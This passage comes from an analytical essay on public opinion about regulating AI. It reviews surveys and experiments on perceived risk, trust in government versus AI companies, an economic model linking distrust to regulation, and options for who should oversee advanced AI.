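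- **Country.** Americans made up only a seventh of the later sample. In India and South Africa people trust technology firms far more than they trust their government, and they may see the firms as partners in regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's data could test this with a separate regression for the American respondents, but their published regression pools all seven countries.
- **Policy.** A slowdown would cost AI companies money, whereas the statement that AI "requires regulation" covers light rules that companies might welcome. Someone who trusts the companies can easily agree with the general statement and still oppose a slowdown.

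The difference in policy is the most convincing of these explanations because it shows why trust in companies could have opposite effects in the two surveys. But it doesn't explain why trust in companies did not predict opposition to bans once perceived risk was in the regression, even though a ban would hurt companies more than a slowdown would. Surveying the same people about light rules, slowdowns and bans would show whether the kind of policy explains the different results.

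### Whether raising perceived risk raises support

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether news can change how dangerous AI seems, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments randomly assigned people to read five news headlines about existential risk (AI causing a catastrophe for humanity), immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

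The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance in one of the experiments but do not report the result in their article.

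Even if fear causes support, such an experiment could easily miss the effect. If the standard deviation on the five-point scale was about 1.2 points, the headlines raised perceived risk by about 0.2 standard deviations. If Bullock and colleagues' coefficient of 0.49 were entirely causal, that increase would raise support for slowing AI down by only 0.1 standard deviations, or about 0.16 points out of 7. An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and the one that measured support for governance had about 750. A few headlines have little influence compared with years of news and personal experience, so small effects in experiments are compatible with a strong effect of fear over time.

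For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and had some of them read an invented political statement about automation and AI. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced statement by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

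This is good evidence that what people hear about AI affects whether they want the government to act, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fear. The pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers, so readers may have responded to that promise or to the idea that a politician could do something about the problem. The question about intervention was also broader than regulation, since intervention could include retraining or support for innovation.

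When Battiston and colleagues asked people which policies they preferred, support for regulation rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. If fear were the only cause, the optimistic statement should have lowered support. Perhaps any discussion of AI makes people think someone should be in charge of it. An experiment could test this by comparing alarming and reassuring messages that don't mention policy, and measuring both perceived risk and support for regulation.

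Other experiments show that the effect varies from person to person. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. On average, this changed support for AI regulation only modestly, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Their knowledge may help them see how a threat to jobs would affect them and what regulation could do about it. General news stories may also be too abstract for everyone else. Battiston and colleagues describe a more personal test by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and for a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

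Reassurance also has mixed effects on demand for government action. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants about AI's environmental benefits. Those participants became more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment and less supportive of regulation, as the alarm claim predicts. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg gave people scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. This reduced their worries but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs.

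Most of these experiments concern jobs or the environment, while rules on advanced AI mainly address catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Someone who wants government action because AI may take her job will not necessarily support safety testing, which would not protect her job. The experiments also manipulated beliefs about AI but not trust in governments or companies, so the evidence on trust is still correlational.

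Fear of extinction seems to be a poor motive for political action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 participants, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab got a similar result in March 2026 from a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Extinction scored 14 out of 100 on willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested. Both tests measured willingness to do something about AI, which is more demanding than agreeing with a policy in a survey. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 percent of participants said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 percent did.

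## Trust in government, distrust of companies and the demand for regulation

Most Americans want their government to regulate AI, even though most doubt that it can do so effectively. In February 2026, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In June, 80 percent told the polling company Verasight that the federal government should have the authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk. Together, these results imply that at least about 47 percent of adults (67 + 80 − 100) favoured that power despite having little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The figure is approximate because the surveys were four months apart.

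Companies inspire little more confidence. In both 2024 and 2026, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly. People who distrust both the government and companies may therefore turn to the government as the lesser evil. If so, support for regulation depends on how much a person trusts the government compared with the companies it would regulate.

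### Trusting an office and trusting its holder

Between Pew's two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. (Both groups include people who lean towards the party.) At least some people were therefore judging the president in office rather than the government as an institution.

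Most of the distrust, however, did not depend on the president's party. When their own party held the White House, 54 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans still lacked confidence. They may doubt that any government can handle the technology, whoever is president. In focus groups for Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), a Democratic voter in California complained that legislators are not AI experts, and an independent in Ohio said that the federal government is very slow.

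Democrats' views moved about twice as far as Republicans', perhaps because policy changed along with the president. Democrats who want strict rules lost a president they liked and an administration inclined to regulate, while Republicans who want such rules gained a president they like but who favours market-led governance.

Confidence in companies also split along party lines, although no election had changed who runs them. The share of Republicans who lacked confidence in companies fell from 60 to 53 percent, while the share of Democrats who did rose from 59 to 65 percent. Some people may see the industry and the administration as allies and judge them together. If so, trust in both would rise and fall with the same elections, and trust in government relative to companies would be steadier than trust in either one.

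Support for regulation shows no such partisan split. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans favoured letting the government block a risky system. If 74 percent of Democrats doubted the government, as Pew found, then at least 57 percent (74 + 83 − 100) would give that power to a government they doubted. They may want the office to have this power because they expect someone better to hold it after the next election.

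Verasight also tested how a politician's name affects support for a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the public. It told a random part of the sample that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69 percent without his name and 64 percent with it. Among Republicans, it was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it. If each version went to about half of the 1,690 respondents, the overall drop is close to what chance could produce, and the drop among Republicans is only slightly clearer. Still, nearly half of Republicans backed the plan when told that a left-wing senator had proposed it, so dislike of a politician seems to weaken support for controlling AI companies without eliminating it.

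### Why the ranking depends on the question

When people rate institutions one at a time, companies do at least as well as the government. Fathom interviewed 2,036 people in late summer 2025 and asked how much they trusted various groups to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails. Fifty percent trusted the technology companies developing AI, 42 percent trusted federal agencies, and 35 percent trusted elected officials in Washington. Companies were ahead of federal agencies among Republicans (55 to 50 percent), Democrats (50 to 40) and independents (41 to 33). Independent experts were trusted most, at 56 percent. Fathom promotes oversight by independent organisations, so it benefits from low scores for both government and companies, but it has no resulting reason to favour companies over agencies.

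Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found that Americans trust AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly. Its score is the share of Americans who trust an institution to do so minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored −14, so more Americans distrusted than trusted them, and the federal government scored lower.

More people would leave decisions about AI safety to the government than to AI companies. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the two disagree about safety, and 49 percent said the government, 15 percent said the companies, and 35 percent were not sure. During a public dispute between the government and Anthropic over a model, Verasight also asked which of them people trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic, but 56 percent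 did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. Republicans favoured the government by 38 to 9 percent, and Democrats also favoured it, despite their low confidence in it.

A conflict of interest could explain why the order changes. People may consider AI companies competent but still want someone else to oversee them because they doubt the companies' honesty or intentions. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15 percent saw both motives equally, and 33 percent did not have enough information to judge. None of these surveys measured views of competence and motives separately, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

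The preference for government is weaker when the alternative is also a form of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment varied whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and people chose government-made rules only about 3 percentage points more often. They had no clear preference about who should make the rules for AI in the workplace, but favoured government for policing and warfare. A respondent might accept a company writing workplace rules, which firms know about, and still refuse to let it overrule a safety agency.

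The order of the questions also mattered. Each person judged three sets of proposals, one for each area, in random order. The preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second set and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. If the preference averaged 3 points across the sets, it must have been less than 1 point in the first. Many people seem to have no settled view on who should write the rules until they have thought about several cases, or perhaps they just get tired and choose by a simple rule.

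### Trust in other countries

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which an average of 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States was last at 31 percent, just below Japan (32) and Hungary (33), while Singapore (81), Indonesia (76) and Malaysia (73) were highest. But people commonly want rules without fully trusting their government. In the same survey, 79 percent of respondents said companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

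Six of the countries in the Ipsos survey were also in Lundgren and Tallberg's study. For these countries, the table compares trust in government, as measured by Ipsos, with support for regulation, as measured by Lundgren and Tallberg. It also shows whose rules people preferred.

| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Whose rules people preferred |
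|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 | Government's |
| Britain | 39% | 5.54 | Government's |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 | Companies', slightly |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 | Government's |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 | No clear preference |
| India | 65% | 4.77 | No clear preference |

Across six countries, demand for regulation is higher where trust in government is lower, with a correlation of −0.90. Six countries is a small sample, and the correlation probably doesn't show that distrust creates demand for regulation. The countries with low trust are also mostly richer, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that richer and better-educated people want more regulation. They also found that people who trusted their government were no less supportive of regulation than people in the same country who did not. If distrust created demand for regulation, those who trusted their government should have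 been less supportive.

The last column shows that trust in government does not alone determine whose rules people want. Americans and Britons trust their government least of the six but still prefer its rules, while Indians and South Africans trust theirs most and show no clear preference. This could be because Americans and Britons trust companies' motives even less, but the table has no figures on trust in companies to test this.

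Surveys of trust in foreign regulators are harder to interpret. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Pew's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* links these answers to how favourably people view each power in general. Few people can know much about Chinese AI law, so many are probably answering based on their general opinion of China.

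Wording also affects how much people seem to trust their own government. In the Pew survey, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. At almost the same time, Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly" and found that only 31 percent trusted the government to do so. Some Americans may have thought their government could regulate AI effectively but not responsibly.

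### A model in which distrust creates demand for rules

Economists studied the same puzzle long before AI became a political issue. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) examines why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. In its simple mathematical model, voters reasonably choose regulation even though they know that officials take bribes.

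In the model, families bring up their children to be either civic or uncivic. Adults can open a business, whose output is a random amount between 0 and 1. A civic person's business harms nobody, but an uncivic person's business causes harm *e* to society, for example through pollution or dangerous products. Because *e* is greater than 1, the harm always exceeds the output. Voters decide whether people need permission to open a business. The officials who grant permission come from the same population and cannot tell civic from uncivic applicants. A civic official therefore refuses everybody to be safe, while an uncivic one grants permission in exchange for a bribe, which only uncivic applicants will pay.

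An uncivic official who asks for a higher bribe collects it from fewer applicants. If the bribe is *b*, a share 1 − *b* of uncivic applicants have businesses productive enough to pay it, so the official maximises *b*(1 − *b*) by charging 0.5.

Let *u* be the share of people who are uncivic. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives to civic businesses, society's average gain per person is

- without regulation: 0.5 − *u* × *e*
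- with regulation: *u*² × 0.5 × (0.75 − *e*)

Without regulation, everyone opens a business, average output is 0.5, and every uncivic business does harm. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability *u*². Half of these applicants can afford the bribe, and their output averages 0.75.

Suppose *e* is 2 and everyone is uncivic. Without regulation, society loses 1.5 per person (0.5 − 2). With thoroughly corrupt regulation, it loses only 0.625 (0.5 × (0.75 − 2)), because the bribe keeps out half of the harmful businesses. Voters would be even better off if officials refused everybody, so they want even more control than they have. If everyone is civic, society gains 0.5 without regulation and nothing with it. With these numbers, voters choose regulation once more than about 27 percent of people are uncivic.

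The model has two stable outcomes because regulation also affects how families raise their children. Under regulation, uncivic people do better because they can buy permission and collect bribes. Without regulation, there are no bribes to collect, and civic people do slightly better. A society can therefore settle into trust with no regulation or distrust with heavy, corrupt regulation, and in either case people's expectations of one another are correct.

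### How good the evidence for the model is

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found more regulation where people trust one another less. The share of people who say "you need to be very careful" in dealing with others accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. People in Nordic and English-speaking countries tend to trust one another more, and can start a business more easily, than people in Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries.

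They also compared individuals within countries, using the World Values Survey. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that people should take more responsibility for providing for themselves and the view that the government should take more. Those with no confidence in major companies were 0.20 points closer to the government end. Those with no confidence in civil servants were only 0.03 points closer, which could easily be chance.

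The paper's most relevant result for AI is that people who distrusted companies wanted more from the government, while people who distrusted civil servants did not want less from it. But an effect of 0.20 on a ten-point scale is small, and the question concerns welfare more than the regulation of business. Someone who wants a state pension may have no opinion on product testing.

In 28 post-communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may be preferable to a market economy. For people who distrusted foreign companies, the difference was about 8 points. Aghion and colleagues take this as evidence that people want state control even when they distrust the state. However, some of these respondents may have distrusted the new government because it had abandoned planning, in which case they would have wanted a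 return to a state they trusted more.

The paper's evidence for the effect of regulation on trust comes from the fall of communist governments, when state control shrank quickly. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by about 8 percentage points more in the formerly communist countries than in the rich democracies, and distrust of civil servants rose by over 12 points more. These findings support the model less fully than Aghion and colleagues claim when they conclude that all of its predictions for this period are confirmed. Distrust of other people, which is central to the model, rose by only 2.5 points more, and this difference was not statistically significant. The comparison between age groups is better evidence, since distrust rose significantly more among the young, whose habits should change first according to the model.

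The link between distrust and regulation also disappears when the comparison covers only poor countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this to the former communist states, which had low trust and light regulation because they had not yet settled into either stable outcome. That may be right, but many other exceptions could also be explained by saying that a country is in transition. The researchers describe their evidence as consistent with distrust affecting regulation, but not as proof that it does.

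Regulating advanced AI differs from the model in three ways. Only a few companies build advanced AI, so the relevant trust is trust in those companies, which a person can lack even if she trusts her neighbours. The officials in the model are as dishonest as the businesses they oversee, whereas a legislature can recruit AI testers for their expertise and forbid them to own shares in the industry. The model's officials also cannot tell safe businesses from dangerous ones, while tests of AI systems are meant to make that distinction. If the tests work, regulation is worth more than in the model. If they don't, a licensing agency would resemble the model's officials, who keep out safe and dangerous businesses alike.

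AI surveys support only part of the theory. In both Bullock and colleagues' American survey and Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, trust in government appears to have at most a small effect on support for regulation, which fits the theory's claim that people back regulators they do not trust. But only the American survey supports the prediction that people who distrust companies want more regulation.

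Another difficulty is that people in Brazil and South Africa are relatively open to letting companies write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with research suggesting that people turn to non-state bodies where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. Aghion and colleagues, however, would expect people with a bad government to want more government. Both can be right if people rely on a weak government when they think business is worse, and turn elsewhere when they see a better alternative.

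### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how someone with little faith in the government can want regulation more than someone with a lot. Suppose a person supports rules on AI when

(share of reckless firms) × (share of their harm the regulator stops) × (harm if all firms were reckless) > cost of the rules.

Suppose AI companies would cause 100 units of harm if all of them were reckless, and regulation would cost 10 units. Carla thinks that 60 percent of the companies are reckless and that the regulator would stop only 30 percent of the harm they do. She expects the rules to prevent 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 units of harm, which is more than they cost, so she supports them. David thinks that 10 percent of the companies are reckless and that the regulator would stop 80 percent of the harm. He expects the rules to prevent only 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units, so he opposes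 them, even though he has far more confidence in the regulator than Carla does.

David would not support the rules even if the regulator stopped all the harm, because they would prevent 10 units of harm and only break even. Carla would support any regulator that stopped more than about 17 percent of the harm.

The calculation may also explain why surveys find such a weak effect of trust in government. If the regulator stopped 50 percent of the harm instead of 30, the benefit of the rules would rise by 12 units for someone with Carla's view of companies but only 2 for someone with David's. Trust in government should therefore matter mainly among people who distrust companies, and an average over everyone will understate its effect on them. Researchers could check this with existing data by estimating the effect separately for people with high and low trust in companies.

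People can also distrust government because they think it is weak or because they think it is dangerous. Carla thinks the regulator is weak, so she expects less benefit from the rules. Someone who fears that officials would use licensing to punish political opponents expects more harm from them. If Carla had that fear and put the extra harm at more than 8 units, she would oppose the rules. The AI Policy Institute's polling may show such an effect, since support for federal oversight was lowest when the question mentioned critics' fear of government influence over private companies. Pew's question about confidence doesn't separate the two kinds of distrust, so people in two countries could give the same answers for different reasons and react very differently to a licensing bill.

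### Other explanations of the puzzle

Many people who lack confidence in the government may think it does too little. A voter who wants strict rules may doubt that an administration opposed to them will regulate AI effectively, so her lack of confidence can follow from her support for regulation. In a 2025 survey of all 50 American states, which Stanford HAI also reports, 41 percent thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27 percent thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. This explanation fits the sharp fall in Democrats' confidence after the change of president well. It fits 2024 less well, because a majority of Democrats already lacked confidence in the government when their own party led it.

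Fear of AI could also lead people both to distrust AI companies and to want regulation, without the distrust itself affecting their support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's results support this explanation. But Bullock and colleagues found that distrust of companies was linked to support for slowing AI down even after they accounted for perceived risk.

Some people may also think of different institutions when they answer different questions, such as politicians when a pollster asks about confidence in the government and laboratory scientists when asked about safety testing. Fathom found 7 points more trust in federal agencies than in elected officials in Washington. That difference is too small to explain why 80 percent support a power to block AI systems when only 42 percent trust federal agencies.

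Each of these explanations probably accounts for a different part of public opinion. Fear of AI seems to best explain why people want rules at all, and distrust of companies' motives seems to best explain why they don't want companies to have the final say. Much of the low confidence in government is probably frustration with a particular administration. The claim that distrust of companies itself creates demand for regulation has the weakest support, because the two studies that tested it on AI had conflicting results.

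An experiment could separate the explanations better than another poll. Researchers could describe a hypothetical agency and randomly vary how competent it is, whether it has abused its powers, and whether the companies it oversees have hidden accidents. If people support regulation because they distrust the government less than the companies, news of hidden accidents should raise support even for an incompetent agency. If fear alone matters, accidents should have the same effect whether companies hid them or reported them at once.

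### Whether such support would last

People who back a regulator only because they trust companies less have little reason to tolerate its mistakes. In the illustration, Carla's expected benefit exceeds the cost by 8 units. For someone who has the same view of companies but expects the regulator to stop 80 percent of the harm, the difference is 38 (48 − 10). Suppose the agency delays a popular medical assistant and the cost of the rules rises to 20. Carla now opposes the rules, while the person who trusts the regulator still supports them. Low trust in government may therefore reduce support for a law only slightly when it is proposed, but much more once it starts to inconvenience people.

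In Verasight's survey, 80 percent of respondents favoured a power to block a system "found to pose a risk", wording that assumes the risk has been established. When asked who should have the final say if companies dispute the government's view of safety, only 49 percent chose the government. Most of the others were unsure, and few sided with the companies. If a real product were blocked, the company would almost always insist in public that it was safe, so some of the 80 percent support could be lost.

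An agency's failures could also strengthen the demand for regulation. Suppose it approves a system that then causes a serious accident. Carla might conclude that 90 percent of companies are reckless and that the regulator stops only 15 percent of the harm. She would still expect the rules to prevent 13.5 units of harm, more than their original cost of 10, so she would still want companies regulated, though she might want new people in charge of the agency.

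The former communist countries show that a wish for state control can persist while trust in officials falls. During the 1990s, distrust of civil servants and the view that competition is harmful both grew there. Support for government ownership of business seems to have grown too, though this is less certain. But survey respondents were giving opinions about the economy in general, and did not have to accept an official's decision to take away a product they used. General demand for AI regulation could similarly persist while one agency after another lost public trust.

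In the United States, people would also associate such a decision with the president. If an agency under his control blocked a popular system, many supporters of the other party would suspect a political motive. Democrats' confidence fell 20 points after the last change of president, which suggests how many might react this way. Democrats and Republicans now support a blocking power almost equally, but pollsters have only asked them about it in the abstract. The party out of office would find it easier to oppose a particular use of that power.

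## Which institutions the public would accept as overseers

Most Americans want someone to oversee advanced AI but have little confidence in either the government or AI companies. The main candidates are a government agency, an independent regulator, the companies themselves, a joint government-industry body, government-licensed private inspectors, and an international body. The table compares them on whether the public has a say (input legitimacy), whether they prevent harm (output legitimacy), and how open and fair their process is.

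| Overseer | What it can claim | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Input: voters can remove the politicians who direct it | Process: those politicians can use it for their own ends |
| Independent regulator | Process: neither companies nor the politicians of the day control its decisions | Input: voters cannot easily remove its officials |
| AI companies | Output: they know their own systems best | Input and process: nobody elected them, and they judge their own products |
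| Public-private body | Input and output: government brings a mandate, and companies bring expertise | Process: companies help to judge themselves, and each side can blame the other |
| Licensed private inspectors | Output, and some input: they are specialists, and government sets their goals | Process: the companies may choose and pay them |
| International body | Output: it can deal with risks that cross borders | Input: it is furthest from any voter |

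Each overseer would need to have the strengths it claims. A government agency that could not hire people able to test AI would lack output legitimacy too, and an independent regulator would lose its main advantage if AI companies supplied most of its budget.

### Government rules or company rules

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to test how much people care who makes the rules. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in purpose, author and level.

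People preferred safety over innovation by 12 points, but government-made over company-made rules by only 3. The table shows these differences by country, in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
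| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The average preference for government depends heavily on China and is only 1.6 points across the other six countries. Chinese respondents may sincerely prefer government rules, but people living under an authoritarian government may also hesitate to say in a survey that they would rather put companies in charge.

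South Africans leaned towards companies about as much as Brazilians did, but their result is less precise because the weighting counts some less educated respondents about 16 times as heavily as the average respondent. A larger sample might therefore show a real preference there.

The preference for government was 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare, but only 0.6 for the workplace, which could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority more readily at work because firms are the main users of AI there. But police forces and armies belong to the state, so people who prefer government rules there are partly preferring that the state regulate itself. The workplace questions come closest to measuring whether people want government to restrain private companies, and the answers showed no clear preference on average.

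These figures somewhat understate people's preferences. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals came from the same kind of author, so authorship could not affect the choice. Dividing the 2.9-point effect by the remaining 57 percent gives about 5 points, so when one proposal came from government and the other from companies, people picked the government's about 52.5 percent of the time. The same calculation for safety gives about 61 percent.

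Americans also split about 52.5 to 47.5, much closer than the 62 to 24 percent split in favor of government-led over company-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The poll question was only about the choice between government and companies, whereas people in the experiment could give more weight to a proposal's purpose.

### What the small effect means

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, having government write the rules made little difference to a proposal's popularity, and the purpose of the rules mattered far more. Their estimates imply that people would choose a national safety rule written by companies about 53 percent of the time, and a national innovation rule written by government about 44 percent of the time. This suggests that public oversight is not the main reason people accept regulation.

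But the experiment may have removed the main reason to prefer government, because it stated what each proposal was for. In real politics, voters have to guess a rule's purpose, and may do so partly from who wrote it. Verasight found that many Americans suspect the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to benefit the companies. The effect of about 3 points is therefore a better estimate of how much people value public authority for its own sake than of how much they would object to self-regulation.

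The survey's introduction described the company option as "private self-regulation", but each proposal stated only who would develop the rules, not who would enforce them. Respondents could therefore accept rules written by companies without accepting that companies should inspect themselves.

Some groups care more about who regulates. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job preferred government by 8.6 points more than people with none of these did. They also put less weight on safety. People who answered all the factual questions about AI correctly also preferred government more strongly. Many legislators and officials belong to the first group, so they may overestimate how much public authority matters to everyone else.

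### A regulator independent of government and companies

The experiment offered only government and companies as overseers, but many people want one that is neither. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, polled 1,928 adults in Britain in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89 percent said it was important that AI is regulated independently, while 1 percent said it was "not at all" important. In the same poll, 84 percent were concerned that the government would favour the technology sector over the public in its rules on AI.

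These results imply that at least 73 percent (89 + 84 − 100) both wanted independent regulation and worried that the government would favour the industry. Many of them probably wanted regulation to be independent of ministers as well as companies. Parker adds that 51 percent did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

Press reports slightly overstated the findings. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes the 89 percent as support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". Parker reports support for those powers separately: 89 percent for letting government or regulators halt the use and distribution of harmful tools, 85 percent for letting them remove such tools from public access, and 82 percent for mandatory safety testing. TechRound reports that 84 percent "fear" the government will put its partnerships with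 large technology companies first, but people can be concerned about this without expecting it to happen.

Many people also want AI companies to be responsible for safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers a survey of 3,513 people in Britain, which the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. When asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 58 percent chose an independent regulator and the same share chose the companies developing AI. People aged 18 to 44 named companies more often than regulators, and people over 55 did the reverse.

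The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that the age difference may reflect trust in different institutions. But "responsible" can refer to blame as well as authority. Most people would hold a carmaker responsible for faulty brakes without wanting it to inspect its own cars. Some of the young people who chose companies may have wanted to hold them accountable for harm, which would be a reason to regulate them more strictly.

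The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 88 percent of respondents thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question grouped the government and regulators together, so the result doesn't show which of them people would prefer to have that power.

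Independence protects a regulator from political pressure but gives voters less influence over it. Half of the respondents in the 2024 survey already felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values. According to Parker, the people who most expect AI to harm them, such as older people and those without higher education, also feel least able to shape how it is governed. An expert regulator that ministers cannot direct would not by itself give them more say, but including members of the public might. In Northern Ireland, 48 percent chose an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement, a higher share than in the rest of the UK, though the sample there was small.

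### Partnerships and international bodies

An overseer could also combine several institutions. Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through RAND's American Life Panel. They asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Seventy-eight percent rated this 6 or higher out of 10, and 48 percent gave it a 10.

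The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could choose a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, the US government, private firms, a foreign government, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the rest, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and smaller shares picked private firms or the US government.

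Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a lack of opinion. This is plausible because the list had no "don't know" option and the subject was unfamiliar. But some people may have rejected every institution listed. The first question gave a non-profit organisation as an example of a responsible entity, yet the list included neither a non-profit nor an independent regulator. Someone who wanted either would also have had to choose "none of the above".

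A regression gives some support to both readings. Compared with people who rated the importance of oversight at 5, those who rated it at 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government. Some of the "none of the above" group may therefore have thought less about the matter. But people who rated oversight at 10 also had only about 0.6 times the odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above", which looks more like distrust than indifference.

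A larger problem is that Sargent and colleagues asked who should manage and operate AI, not who should regulate it. They chose this wording because they thought the public would find it easier than an abstract question about governance, and because some proposals would restrict the most capable systems to approved operators. But respondents who chose the US government were choosing state-run AI. A person could reject that and still want a federal agency to inspect privately run systems, just as someone can oppose a state airline and support government air-safety inspectors. The result is therefore weak evidence that Americans would prefer a partnership as a regulator.

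A public-private partnership that ran AI could bring together companies, universities and public laboratories under shared security rules. If it regulated AI instead, companies would help judge themselves, so the expertise that makes the partnership attractive would come with a conflict of interest.

International bodies have a clearer claim to output legitimacy, meaning legitimacy based on results, because companies can move to countries with weak rules and governments may weaken their own rules to attract them. Sargent and colleagues describe a possible body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would keep a register of approved operators and inspect the sites where they train AI.

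In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, public support for international rules was weakest in the US and China, the two leading developers of AI, whose participation in an agreement matters most. People in five other countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. In the RAND survey, concern about Chinese leadership in AI was associated with a preference for American institutions. People who rated this concern at 10 had about twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" as those who rated it at 5, and about 1.7 times the odds of choosing private firms.

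International rules may be easier to introduce first for warfare. The average preference for international rules was 5.0 points for military AI, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. People may see more need for a common rule to protect them from another country's weapons than from their own employer. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules even for warfare.

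### Private regulators with a government licence

Another proposal tries to combine public goals with private expertise. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that existing approaches to AI regulation have two weaknesses. Governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough, which they call a technical deficit. When governments leave the details to industry bodies instead, unelected people decide questions of values, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation, which they call a democratic deficit. The technical deficit could weaken the output legitimacy of government regulation, and the democratic deficit could weaken the input legitimacy of industry standards.

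Their solution is a market in regulation, which they first proposed in 2019. It would work in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent bank transactions or a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
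4. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set.

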